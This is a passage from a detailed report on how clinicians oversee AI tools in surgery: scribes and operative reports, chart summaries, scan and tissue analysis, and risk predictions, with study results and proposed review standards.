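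Consultant360 reports that a second randomised trial, of 66 clinicians, also found less exhaustion and no drift in the software's performance. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a larger, non-randomised comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. The scribe users saved a modest amount of time overall but spent about as long on records outside working hours as the other clinicians.

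Time saved is hard to interpret as a measure of oversight, because a clinician who signs an AI draft without reading it saves more time than one who checks every line. The trials' time figures do not show whether the saving came from faster writing or lighter checking.

### Chart summaries before surgery

Before an operation, a language model can search a patient's letters, test results and old notes, choose what matters and summarize it in about a page. The summary may repeat an old mistake from the record, but the most common failure seems to be omission. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* tabulates a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which 2 of 100 AI summaries included invented information and 25 left something out. The reviewers judged that one of the 100 could cause moderate harm.

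The same table includes a study by Song and colleagues of 50 notes that clinicians wrote with help from a smaller model. Six had omissions, and one described procedures that had never happened. An invented operation could lead a surgeon to plan around scar tissue that isn't there, but the surgeon can ask the patient about it. An omission is harder to notice, because if the summary for the woman with gallstones leaves out her blood thinner, nothing in it will prompt the surgeon to ask.

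The only way to catch every omission in a summary is to read the full chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A more realistic approach is for the surgeon to check a few items that would be dangerous to miss, going to the source every time, whatever the summary contains. For a gallbladder operation, these would include blood thinners, allergies, previous abdominal surgery and past problems with anaesthesia.

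### Operative reports from dictation and video

Surgeons have long produced operative reports by dictating them or by editing a template that describes every step of the standard operation. AI that turns dictation into a report can make the same mistakes as a scribe. Templates add another kind of error, because a step that the surgeon skipped stays in the report unless somebody deletes it. A language model trained on thousands of such reports might similarly fill gaps with the usual steps, because they are the most likely text.

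Surgeons' own operative reports often omit recommended details. *Adequate reporting among ventral hernia repair operative reports* examined 1,011 reports by 693 American surgeons and found that only 35.7% contained at least 70% of the recommended details. The reports came from a medical-legal database, so they may be worse than average. Surgeons sometimes dictate reports hours or days after the operation, and this delay makes the reports worse, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Surgical Storytelling*.

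Software that writes operative reports from video does not depend on the surgeon's memory. In a study in the journal of the American College of Surgeons, Khanna, Wolf and colleagues compared AI reports with surgeons' reports for 158 robotic prostate removals. The software recognised each step on the video and assembled a report from text its developers had prepared for each step. Experts checked both reports against the video and found a clinically significant discrepancy in 27.2% of the surgeons' reports and 12.7% of the AI reports. They found a discrepancy of any kind in 53.2% and 29.1%, respectively.

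This is the best evidence in favour of AI operative reports, and it is fairly strong: the AI produced roughly half as many seriously wrong reports as surgeons did. But the comparison favours software that works from video, because the reports were judged against the same video. A camera inside the abdomen does not record why a surgeon changed the plan or how the tissue felt. The study also covered only one type of operation at one referral centre, and it compared AI reports with surgeons' reports, whereas hospitals are more likely to have surgeons sign AI drafts.

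General-purpose models that write freely from video have done worse. In *Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery*, the drafts for gallbladder operations were about 90% complete but only 64% to 71% correct. For clipping and cutting the duct and artery, one model's text was 100% complete and 33.3% correct, and the other's was 93.3% complete and 6.7% correct. Newer models may do much better, but reviewers still have reason to be careful, because a draft with every heading filled in looks finished even when its content is wrong.

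### One sentence in a gallbladder report

Suppose the woman's gallbladder is badly inflamed, and the surgeon cuts the cystic duct after clearing only part of the tissue around it. The AI draft contains the usual phrase, "critical view of safety obtained". The surgeon reads the draft an hour later, after starting another case. The anatomy had seemed clear during the operation, so the phrase matches the surgeon's memory, and the surgeon signs the note.

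Three days later the woman comes to the emergency department with pain and a fever. The doctor on duty reads the report and thinks a bile duct injury is unlikely, so he or she delays the scan until morning. An accurate report might have changed that decision. Dayan and colleagues suggest that when a surgeon has not achieved the view, the patient may need longer observation in hospital and prompt investigation.

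The hospital's quality team also relies on the phrase when it counts the operation as one that met the safety standard. If a second surgeon has to repair the duct, the report will mislead them about what the first surgeon saw. If the woman sues, lawyers on both sides will quote the phrase. A chart summary may repeat it years later, and a company that trains software on operative reports may use this one as an example of a correctly performed operation.

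False entries of this kind are common even without AI. Dayan and colleagues had three expert surgeons review videos of 279 gallbladder operations at a hospital in Tel Aviv. The experts judged that the surgeon had not achieved the critical view in 72, but the operative reports recorded it as achieved in 59 of those 72. Dayan and colleagues suggest faulty recall, templates that assume success, and worry about lawsuits as reasons. If the mistake comes from the surgeon's memory, asking the same surgeon to check an AI draft from memory will not correct it.

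The AI platform in the study wrongly recorded the view as achieved in only 10 of the 72 cases where it was missing, but failed to recognise it in 63 of the 207 operations where the experts thought the surgeon had achieved it. About half of its warnings would therefore have been false alarms, so it is poorly suited to writing this part of the report but potentially useful for prompting a second look. Rewatching the relevant clip whenever the platform failed to find the view would have meant reviewing 125 operations and would have caught 62 of the 72 missing views. Even the experts were unanimous in only three quarters of cases, so some of these reviews would end in disagreement.

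### What a signature proves

A surgeon's signature on a document establishes who takes responsibility for it, but is weak evidence that the surgeon read the document, because surgeons have to sign even when they had no time to check.

Edits are somewhat better evidence, but hospitals can easily misread them. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI notes unchanged. This doesn't necessarily indicate careless signing, because the physicians who rated drafts found no problem in 68% of them. Heavy editing doesn't necessarily indicate errors either. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes but reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated, so they may have been editing for style. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, which probably reflects personal habits as much as the quality of the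 drafts.

Computer logs can sometimes prove that a review did not happen. Reading a 400-word note at an ordinary 250 words a minute takes about a minute and a half, so a surgeon who signs it five seconds after opening it has not read it. A longer time does not prove that the surgeon read the note, since it can sit open on the screen while the surgeon takes a phone call.

### Existing rules on signing and review

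American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must meet federal conditions. One, 42 CFR 482.51, requires an operative report "written or dictated immediately following surgery and signed by the surgeon", according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations. The report must describe the techniques, the findings and any tissue that the surgeon removed or altered. The rule does not specify who or what may write the draft, or how the surgeon should check it, so a surgeon who signs an AI-written report without reading it would seem to meet its wording.

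"Immediately" is also open to interpretation, and hospitals set their own limits. CAMC, a hospital group in West Virginia, requires the surgeon to complete and authenticate the full report before the patient moves to the next level of care, for example before leaving the recovery unit. If that is impossible, the surgeon has to write a brief note in the meantime.

As enacted, Texas Senate Bill 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review the records it creates in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. An earlier version covered AI used "for diagnostic or other purposes" and would have required practitioners to check all the resulting information for accuracy before entering it in a patient's record. The enacted law may not cover a scribe that only drafts notes, because that use may not count as diagnostic.

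England has more detailed guidance. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user responsible for the accuracy of the record and requires a check every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", but sets no limit in minutes or hours. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns of automation bias and tells organisations to audit their documentation and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The clinician's check matters more because British regulators do not treat some scribes that only transcribe and summarise as medical devices.

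The English guidance allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. There are good privacy reasons for this, but deletion removes the only independent evidence of what people said. This could undermine the rest of the guidance, because if a surgeon signs without reading the summary, the organisation may then delete the material that would have exposed an error.

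Ontario's auditor general has recommended that clinicians confirm they have reviewed an AI note before it becomes final, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). This would make the duty to review explicit. But if the confirmation is a single tick box, it will have the same weakness as the signature.

### What a standard for notes must fix

A standard should first list the facts that a surgeon must confirm one at a time. These would be the diagnosis, side of the body, drugs and doses, allergies, and plan in a clinic note, and would include the structures divided, tissue removed and any complications in an operative report. The fields should start empty so that the surgeon enters each fact before seeing the AI's version. For the critical view of safety, the form could replace the usual phrase with the three criteria that Dayan and colleagues used. The surgeon would record whether they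 had cleared the triangle of fat and scar tissue, separated the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and seen exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. The form should allow "not achieved" as an answer, with room for an explanation, since stopping or changing the operation may have been the right decision.

The rest of the draft needs links to its sources. *Large Language Models in Surgery* notes that users often cannot see what a model's statement is based on. Clicking on a sentence should play the relevant few seconds of audio or video or open the original document, and the software should flag any sentence without a source. With a link, the clinician who changed the splint to a brace could have checked which was right in seconds. Links do not reveal omissions, so the software could also list the drugs, allergies and symptoms that appear in the transcript but not in the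 draft.

Hospitals should also keep the original AI draft, the signed version and the edits between them. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the AI or the surgeon introduced an error. A hospital could also keep a random sample of recordings for a fixed period, which NHS England's exception for safety monitoring appears to allow. Keeping every recording indefinitely would be hard to justify to patients. When surgeons sign a note, they should not know whether its recording is in the sample.

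An auditor could then compare the recording, the draft and the signed note to measure how often surgeons catch errors in real work, without planting any. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as in the Davis pilot, the hospital would need to audit about 1,100 drafts to find 59 serious errors, the minimum calculated earlier for showing a miss rate below 5%. That is a lot of recordings for one department to review, but several hospitals using the same scribe could share the work.

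Finally, a standard needs a time limit for signing. For operative reports, CAMC's rule is a sensible model, because the report is ready before another team takes over and while the surgeon's memory is fresh. Surgeons could have until the end of the day to sign clinic notes. A deadline alone might make matters worse if it pushes surgeons to sign 25 notes in the ten minutes before an operation, so the hospital would also have to schedule enough clinic time for review.

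## AI analysis of scans and tissue images

AI image tools should be easier to oversee than AI note-writing tools. The scan behind an AI marking normally stays in the patient's file, where a radiologist or surgeon can open it, whereas a hospital may delete the recording behind an AI-written note. But oversight also depends heavily on what the software does. It may flag a finding on a scan, outline organs and vessels to build a 3D model for planning, or classify a piece of tissue during the operation. A radiologist checks a flagged finding at a desk and has years of training in that task, while a surgeon who receives a tissue result is in the middle of an operation and may not be able to read the microscope image.

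### Finding something on a scan

Suppose the woman with gallstones has a CT scan for her pain and software searches it for stones. Meyer, Wasserthal and colleagues (2026) built such a tool at the University Hospital of Basel and describe it in *Automated detection of gallbladder stones using a deep learning algorithm*. The tool takes about 30 seconds per scan and draws a red box around each suspected stone. The radiologist compares the boxes with the original images and writes the report, which may be all the surgeon sees.

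Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. The Basel tool flagged 29 of 30 scans with stones (a sensitivity of 96.7%) and cleared 25 of 30 without them (a specificity of 83.3%).

How often a flag is right depends on how common gallstones are, as well as on these two figures. Meyer and colleagues put the prevalence among Western adults at 10% to 20%. At 10%, 1,000 scans would include 100 patients with stones and 900 without. The software would flag about 97 of the patients with stones and 150 of those without, so only about 39% of its flags would be right. The false alarms should take little time to check, since the box shows the radiologist where to look. The false alarms in Basel included a blood vessel beside the gallbladder and a normal fold inside it.

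When the software misses a stone, the radiologist takes longer to find it, because they have to read the whole scan as if the software had not read it. In a larger set of scans with stones, the tool flagged 149 of the 151 in which a doctor had rated the stones easy to see, but only 8 of the 21 in which they were hard to see. It therefore helps least with the stones that a radiologist is also most likely to miss. The study treated the original radiology reports as correct, so if the radiologist and the software both missed a stone, the study counted the software's answer as correct.

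If software that sorts scans by urgency misses a bleed, the radiologist still reads the scan, but perhaps hours later, and the surgeon doesn't learn of the bleed until then.

### Outlining anatomy for a 3D plan

To build a 3D model, software labels every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) as liver, vein, bile duct, tumour or something else, a process called segmentation. The surgeon sees coloured shapes that can be rotated on a screen, with clean edges even where the scan was blurred. *Automated surgical planning with nnU-Net* (Olthof, Fusaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Cancer Institute does this for liver surgery. Staff correct the software's outlines, and the whole process takes about 15 minutes per patient instead of several hours. The researchers advise always checking the tumours against a radiologist's annotations.

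Developers usually score segmentation with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the software's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two volumes. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose the woman's bile ducts fill 1,000 voxels, and the software outlines them perfectly except for one missed branch of 30 voxels. The shared volume is 970 voxels, so Dice is 2 × 970 ÷ (970 + 1,000), or 0.985. At the voxel size of the Dutch scans, the missing branch could be a duct 2 millimetres wide and 14 millimetres long. The software would get the same score if it kept every branch but left out 30 voxels from the surface of the ducts. If it left out 200 surface voxels, Dice would fall to 0.889, but its outline would be more useful to a surgeon deciding which duct to cut, because it would still show every branch.

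A surgeon could cut a bile duct branch that is missing from the AI's outline. In a few people, the duct that drains the right side of the liver joins the cystic duct. A surgeon who doesn't know this might clip the cystic duct below the junction and block the flow of bile from that side. Ozkaya, Atik and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence and clinical significance of biliary and pancreatic duct variations*, found some variation in 522 of 973 patients who had an MRI scan of their bile ducts, and this arrangement in 4. At that rate, a test set of 18 patients, as in the Dutch study, would have about a 7% chance of including even one such patient. Even a perfect outline of a scan may omit ducts that the scan doesn't show clearly. Ozkaya and colleagues could not reliably see the duct of Luschka, a small duct that can leak bile after gallbladder surgery.

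*Same Branches, Different Trees* (Owusu-Ansah, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the Dice example in the arteries of the heart. The study used segmented CT scans to simulate blood flow and decide whether a narrowed artery needed treatment. For one patient, two segmentations had Dice scores of 0.87 and 0.88. The first had a break where an artery divides, so the simulation left out everything beyond the break, and the result was to defer treatment. The second kept the junction intact, and the result was to treat.

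The researchers also scored how many junctions each segmentation kept connected. In severe disease, the simulated decision matched the one based on the correct anatomy 80.6% of the time in the quarter of cases with the lowest junction scores, and 90.0% in the quarter with the highest. Because both decisions came from the same simulator, the comparison shows that broken junctions can change a decision, but not which decision was better for the patient.

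A low Dice score can be just as misleading when the surgeon needs a location, because the exact outline may hardly matter. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* describes a tool that located where the bile duct divides with 93.3% clinical accuracy, despite a Dice score of only 0.47.

Better measures exist. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends treating very small structures as objects to find, and *Beyond Volume Overlap* (2026) proposes a measure that separates missed branches from false ones. But a hospital should start from the surgical decision when setting acceptance criteria. For gallbladder surgery, it could measure the share of patients in whom the model shows every duct that enters the area where the surgeon will cut, and the model with a Dice score of 0.985 would fail on that measure.

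The test also needs enough patients with dangerous anatomy. To show that software misses fewer than 5% of right ducts that join the cystic duct, the developer would need 59 patients with this anatomy and no misses, by the same calculation used earlier for seeded errors. At a rate of 4 in 973, the developer would have to search about 14,000 scans to find them, so hospitals would have to pool their cases.

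### Surgeons' plans with and without AI

The best recent evidence on surgical plans is *Artificial intelligence driven 3D reconstruction for enhanced lung surgery planning* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Ten surgeons at three Chinese hospitals each planned 140 past lung operations twice, once with ordinary CT images alone and once with those images plus an AI-built 3D model. Half of them started with the AI, and the two rounds were at least four weeks apart.

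The surgeons correctly identified a median of 87% of the anatomical structures in a case with the AI, compared with 78% without it. Their choice of operation matched an expert panel's 85% of the time, up from 77%. The number of plans that would have removed the wrong area fell by 73%, and the number with too narrow a margin around the tumour fell by about half. The number that would have removed too much lung hardly changed. The surgeons also saved about a minute per case, which implies that planning took about three minutes instead of four, too little time to check every branch of a lung's arteries against the original scan.

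This is good evidence that the models improve plans, but the study has limitations. Infervision, which makes the software, partly funded it. The expert panel used hand-built 3D models to set the correct answers, which may have favoured surgeons who also saw a 3D model. The study excluded poor-quality scans and patients who had already had lung surgery, and it included few rare variants. *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery* warns that software trained on typical anatomy may mislabel small or unusual vessels, the ones surgeons most need help with.

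The study only partly shows whether surgeons corrected the AI's mistakes. They complained about the model in 14 of 1,400 readings, including two in which it had labelled veins as arteries. Their accuracy in those 14 was still 82%, so they seem to have worked around the faults they noticed. The count leaves out any faults they missed. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI could mislead surgeons about which operation to choose, especially for patients who might need only part of a lobe removed.

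Staff in the Dutch study corrected the software's output, but it is hard to tell how thoroughly. In the 18 test patients, the software found an average of 77% of each patient's tumours and typically marked one false tumour per patient. When the hospital then used it to plan 10 real operations, staff changed the tumour markings more than any other part of its output. The software also marked three small tumours that radiologists had missed, and a radiologist later confirmed that they were malignant.

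The corrections to the blood vessels are harder to interpret. For the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver, Olthof and colleagues found a Dice score of 0.74 when they compared the software's outline with one that people had drawn from scratch, and 0.98 when they compared it with the version that staff had corrected for surgery. The patients were different, which may explain part of the gap. But people who start from a finished outline probably leave most of it alone, even in places where they would have drawn it differently. Many of those differences would not matter in surgery. Still, the score of 0.98 mostly measures how little the staff changed, and a careless check would also produce a high score.

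It is less certain whether better plans help patients. Chen and colleagues describe a randomised trial of 3D reconstruction that found no significant difference in operating time, though they suspect the trial was too small to detect one. They also point out that surgeons correct most planning errors once they can see the anatomy, which would reduce any benefit from better plans. *Short-term efficacy evaluation of artificial intelligence-based three-dimensional reconstruction of chest CT* reports better lung function six months after AI-planned surgery than after surgery in which a wire marked the tumour. One surgeon did all the operations, patients were matched instead of randomised, and the groups differed in how the surgeon located the tumour as well as in the use of AI.

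### Classifying tissue during the operation

A surgeon removing a brain tumour may need to know what a piece of tissue is before deciding how much more to take. Usually, a pathologist prepares a frozen section by freezing, slicing and staining the sample, then examines it under a microscope. Stimulated Raman histology uses lasers to make an image of fresh tissue without freezing, slicing or staining it. Making the image takes about three minutes, and the AI takes about one more to classify it. The surgeon sees an image that resembles a stained slide, along with a tumour score or the name of a tumour type. A pathologist can check the same image or prepare a frozen section, but *Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery* describes the standard process as slow and resource-intensive.

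Fürtjes, Al Shughri and colleagues tested two AI programs on tissue from 143 patients in Cologne and Freiburg whose brain tumours seemed to have returned (*Performance of intraoperative artificial intelligence-assisted label-free stimulated Raman histology*, 2026). These cases are hard to diagnose because dead tissue left by earlier radiotherapy can look like tumour. Two neuropathologists read every image without knowing the diagnosis.

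The first program only detects whether an image shows tumour. Its results matched the pathologists' on 185 of 187 tumour images (98.9%) but on only 53 of 75 images without tumour (70.7%). A surgeon who acted on the 22 false alarms might have removed brain tissue unnecessarily. Raising the program's cut-off score from 40 to 59 would have reduced the false alarms to 6 but increased the missed tumours from 2 to 9. The researchers chose the new cut-off using the same images, so it needs testing on other patients. The better cut-off depends on the operation. Next to an area that controls speech, a false alarm could harm the patient more than a small piece of tumour left behind.

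The second program identifies the type of tumour. Its answer matched the final pathology diagnosis on 123 of 262 images (46.9%). Accuracy was 61.8% for patients who had previously had only surgery, and 39.0% for those who had also had radiotherapy and drugs. The researchers suspect that the training data included too few treated tumours. *Artificial intelligence-based analysis and diagnosis of intradural extramedullary spinal tumors* used the same imaging method, and its best model was 94.3% accurate. That figure would greatly overstate the accuracy to expect for patients with recurrent brain tumours.

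Of the 382 images the researchers collected, the pathologists judged 120 too poor for a diagnosis. The software's built-in quality check would have let 110 of those 120 through, so a surgeon working alone would have received an answer for most of them. The accuracy figures exclude all 120, so they describe how the program performs after a pathologist has rejected the poor images. A stricter check that the researchers devised would have stopped 84 of the 120, but also 61 of the 262 usable images.

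Fürtjes and colleagues did not measure whether surgeons followed or corrected the AI's answers. Most of the samples came from the core of the suspected tumour, so the results may not apply to its margin, where a few tumour cells can be scattered through normal brain.

### When the radiologist and surgeon see the same marking

When a radiologist and a surgeon each read a scan, one may notice what the other missed. If both look at the same AI model's output before reading the scan, they may miss the same things.

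A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 patients have an unusual duct and, without AI, the radiologist and the surgeon each miss it 10% of the time, independently of each other. The AI model shows the duct in 95% of these patients, and each clinician then misses it only 2% of the time. In the other 5%, the model leaves the duct out, and a clinician who trusts the model misses it half the time.

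| Who sees the AI model | Radiologist misses | Surgeon misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Both | 44 | 44 | 13 |
| Surgeon only | 100 | 44 | 4 |

With the AI, each clinician misses less than half as many ducts, but the number that both miss rises from 10 to 13. The model also missed nearly all of those 13. The safest arrangement is for one of the two clinicians to read the scan without the AI.

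The result depends on how often clinicians miss what the AI leaves out. If they missed it less than about 44% of the time, two clinicians with AI would do better than two without it. The 50% used here is not extreme, since surgeons in the overlay experiment accepted 60.6% of the wrong overlays. The assumption that readers err independently is less realistic, because a blurred scan is hard for everyone. Two unaided readers would therefore miss more than 10 ducts, and the benefit of one unaided reader would be smaller than in the table.

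Experience may protect some readers from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans. When the AI marked a bulge that was not there, the number of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 19 of 30. A senior surgeon could still be inexperienced at reading this kind of scan. Experience offered less protection in Dratsch's mammography experiment, where wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

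However, second readers do not always defer to software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after an AI with those who read after a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI reading first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. None of these experiments paired a radiologist with a surgeon, who often starts from the radiologist's conclusion.

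### Requirements for image tools

The surgeon should always be able to view the original images, including in the operating room. Clicking on a vessel in the 3D model should open the matching part of the scan, and the surgeon should be able to turn off the AI's markings. The surgeon could then check the two or three structures that matter most when there is no time to check the whole model.

Each AI output also needs a named reader with the right training, usually a radiologist for scans and a pathologist for tissue. The record should show whether that person looked at the images before or after seeing the AI's answer. For any structure the surgeon plans to cut, either the radiologist or the surgeon should look at the images first without the AI.

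Clinicians need to see how uncertain a result is, and a confidence score alone is not enough. The program that named brain tumours gave its correct answers higher scores on average, but about 36% of its answers with a score of 64 or more were wrong. The display should therefore show the measured accuracy of answers with the given score in similar patients. It should also state the smallest duct or vessel that the scan can show. If an image is too poor, the software should give no answer and prompt for another sample or scan.

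Hospitals need a rule for resolving disagreements between clinicians and AI, and staff with time to apply it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which replacing the second radiologist with AI preserved cancer detection but increased the number of cases that needed a further decision by 38%. Before planned surgery, a second radiologist could resolve the disagreement. During an operation, the surgeon should choose the option that doesn't rule out the other, such as pausing to send another sample.

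An AI image should never be the only reason for an irreversible step. Even an accurate model can mislead the surgeon if the software aligns it badly with the patient's body. The surgeon should confirm the identity of the cystic duct from the anatomy in view before clipping it. If that is impossible, the surgeon should order an X-ray of the bile ducts or stop. In brain surgery, the surgeon should wait for the pathologist's findings before removing tissue whose loss could leave the patient unable to speak.

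## Risk predictions and treatment recommendations

A surgeon can't compare a predicted risk with a scan or recording, but can check which facts went into the prediction and how often similar predictions came true in similar patients. Both checks require some knowledge of how prediction models work.

### From patient data to an alert

Many risk models use logistic regression. A program uses the records of thousands of past patients to work out how much weight to give each fact, such as age, a diagnosis or a blood result. For a new patient, the model adds up the weighted facts to get a score, s, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). Newer methods replace the sum with a more complicated calculation, but the surgeon still sees a probability.

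Suppose the woman with gallstones has a score of −2, which gives a 12% risk of a serious complication, but her record wrongly lists heart failure, which added 0.7 to the score. Her correct score is −2.7, and her risk is about 6%. Missing facts can instead make the estimated risk too low. MedPath's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, the registration of a Danish trial, describes a model whose developers assumed that patients did not have a diagnosis if it was missing from their records.

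A threshold turns the probability into an alert or a recommendation. For example, the software might label patients with a predicted risk above 10% as "high risk" and recommend a bed in intensive care after surgery. A fixed threshold only makes sense if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match how often events occur. Of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 12%, about 12 should have the complication.

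Developers often report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the complication was given a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't have it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A model that predicted double every patient's true risk would have the same AUC as one that predicted the true risks, because the order of the patients would not change, but many more patients would be over the threshold.

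Calibration and ranking can both get worse when a model moves to a new hospital. Celotto, Bao and Spolverato write in *Artificial intelligence in gastrointestinal surgical oncology* (2026) that few developers test their models on outside patients and that performance frequently declines when they do. They add that machine learning has not consistently outperformed well-calibrated conventional statistical models, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the newer model is better.

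### Acting on a predicted leak

After removing a diseased piece of bowel, a surgeon usually joins the two ends. If the join leaks, bowel contents escape into the abdomen and can cause a fatal infection. Suppose that 8% of patients have a leak and that a model predicts leaks with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity at its chosen threshold. The results for 1,000 patients would be as follows.

| | Leak | No leak | Total | Share who leak |
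|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 184 | 248 | 26% |
| Not flagged | 16 | 736 | 752 | 2% |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 | 8% |

The 26% is the model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the event. As with the gallstone software's flags, this share falls when the condition is rarer. The share would be 14% in a hospital where only 4% of patients leak.

A flagged patient has about three times the average risk of a leak, but the join will probably not leak. The higher risk justifies precautions that do little harm, such as checking the blood supply to the join again, repeating blood tests for inflammation and ordering a scan early if the patient gets worse. The flag is a weaker reason for a diverting stoma, an opening in the abdomen that keeps stool away from the join while it heals. If all 248 flagged patients had a stoma, 184 of them would have one even though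 they would not have had a leak, and they would usually need another operation to close it. The flag could still be enough to justify a stoma if the surgeon already had doubts about the join.

The surgeon can reasonably keep an unflagged patient on routine care. But a fifth of all leaks (16 of 80) occur in this group, so the absence of a flag doesn't rule out a leak. If the patient develops a fever and abdominal pain on the fourth day, the surgeon should order the scan anyway, since the prediction predates those symptoms.

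The right threshold depends on what the surgeon will do with the result. If B is the benefit of acting for a patient who would otherwise leak, and H is the harm of acting for a patient who would not, acting is worthwhile when the risk of a leak is above H ÷ (H + B). For example, if the benefit of extra monitoring is 19 times its harm but the benefit of a stoma is only three times its harm, the thresholds are 5% for monitoring and 25% for a stoma, so a single "high risk" label would not suit both decisions.

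### AI-guided care for colorectal cancer surgery

One Danish hospital has tested whether acting on predictions helps patients, and Rosen and colleagues reported the results in *Clinical implementation of an AI-based prediction model* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). The researchers developed the model on registry data from 18,403 patients, tested it on another 806 and then used it in the care of 194, according to *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026).

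The model estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of surgery. In *Exploring Colorectal Cancer Surgeons Experience of Their Interactions*, a master's thesis on the tool, Clinch and Ebbesen (2023) report that surgeons copied information from the patient's record into the software, which returned a percentage and one of four risk groups: A (below 1%), B (1% to 5%), C (5% to 15%) or D (above 15%). Surgeons used the result at the conference where specialists agree on each patient's treatment.

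Each risk group had its own package of care before, during and after the operation, and the packages became more intensive as the risk rose. University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions physical training, nutrition and home visits. The prediction changed how the hospital prepared and looked after a patient, but the developers did not intend it for deciding whether to operate. The surgeon always made the final decision and had to tick a box acknowledging this before getting a result.

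Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of the 194 patients in the AI-guided group and 28.0% of the 806 who had earlier received standard care. That is about 37 patients in the AI-guided group, compared with about 54 expected at the earlier rate. Medical complications occurred in 23.7% of the AI-guided group and 37.3% of the standard-care group. The university also reports a 35% drop in readmissions and a potential saving of 18,000 Danish kroner per patient. It describes the tool as tested on 1,000 patients, which seems to be the two groups combined, so fewer than a fifth of them received AI-guided care.

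These are large improvements in outcomes that matter to patients, and few surgical prediction models have shown comparable results. But the study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements at the hospital could explain part of the difference. It also introduced the model and the care packages together, so it cannot separate their effects, as Nikitaras and colleagues point out. Exercise and better nutrition might have helped just as much if surgeons had chosen the patients without the model.

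The randomised AIDPRO-CRC trial, which uses a newer version of the model, should settle this. Surgeons enter the same 12 facts for every patient, then either see the software's estimate or choose a risk group unaided. Patients in the same risk group receive the same care whether or not the surgeon saw the estimate, so any difference in complications should come from the predictions. DecenTrialz's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial* listed the trial as recruiting in January 2026, with a target of 1,200 patients at seven sites.

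Surgeons in the trial may overrule the model and move a patient to a different group. They must then record the decision in the trial software, the patient's health record and the trial's case form. Requiring all three records is sensible for research, but in ordinary care it would make disagreeing with the model more work than agreeing.

In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version in simulated conferences at four hospitals. Their case-by-case results cover 24 patients, each assessed by four teams. Teams that could see the model's risk group chose a different one in 12 of 48 decisions, and teams that could not see it did so in 7 of 48. There is therefore no sign that the teams simply copied the model, but the numbers are small, and the clinicians who took part were generally the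 ones most interested in the tool. Ismail Gögenur, who worked on both this study and the hospital study, is a founder and shareholder of the company that sells the software used to display the predictions.

A correct risk estimate can still lead to a bad decision, as one simulated case shows. A woman with a bowel tumour was in group D, partly because of severe anaemia and poor physical function. Many on the team debated whether to operate until one surgeon said, "But she is bleeding!" The tumour was causing the anaemia and probably much of the weakness, so removing it could improve both. The model counted the anaemia and weakness as separate risk factors and could not account for surgery treating them.

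### Predicted gains in spine surgery

Some impressive figures for decision support are model predictions rather than patient outcomes. The Cleveland Clinic built a platform using data from more than 55,000 spine operations. Peregrin (2026), in *AI Is "Rewiring" Neurosurgery Through Clinical Decision Support*, reports observed outcomes for 3,000 patients, more than half of whom improved meaningfully after a lumbar laminectomy, an operation that removes bone to relieve pressure on nerves in the lower back. Modelling suggested that AI-guided decisions could raise the success rate above 75% and save up to $25,000 per case, but these gains are hypothetical.

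A success rate can also rise without any patient doing better. Suppose 55 of 100 patients improve after surgery, and a model advises against operating on 35 of the 100, including 5 who would have improved. The success rate rises from 55% to 77% among the 65 who still have surgery, but 5 fewer people improve. Sparing the other 30 a useless operation might justify that loss, but the success rate alone isn't enough to judge. A trial would also have to follow the patients who did not have surgery.

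### Predicting low blood pressure during anaesthesia

The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product from Edwards Lifesciences, shows that a model can predict well and still add little to what clinicians already know. It warns anaesthetists of hypotension (low blood pressure), which is associated with kidney injury and other complications after surgery. The software analyses the shape of the patient's blood pressure wave and produces a number from 0 to 100. Its developers defined hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

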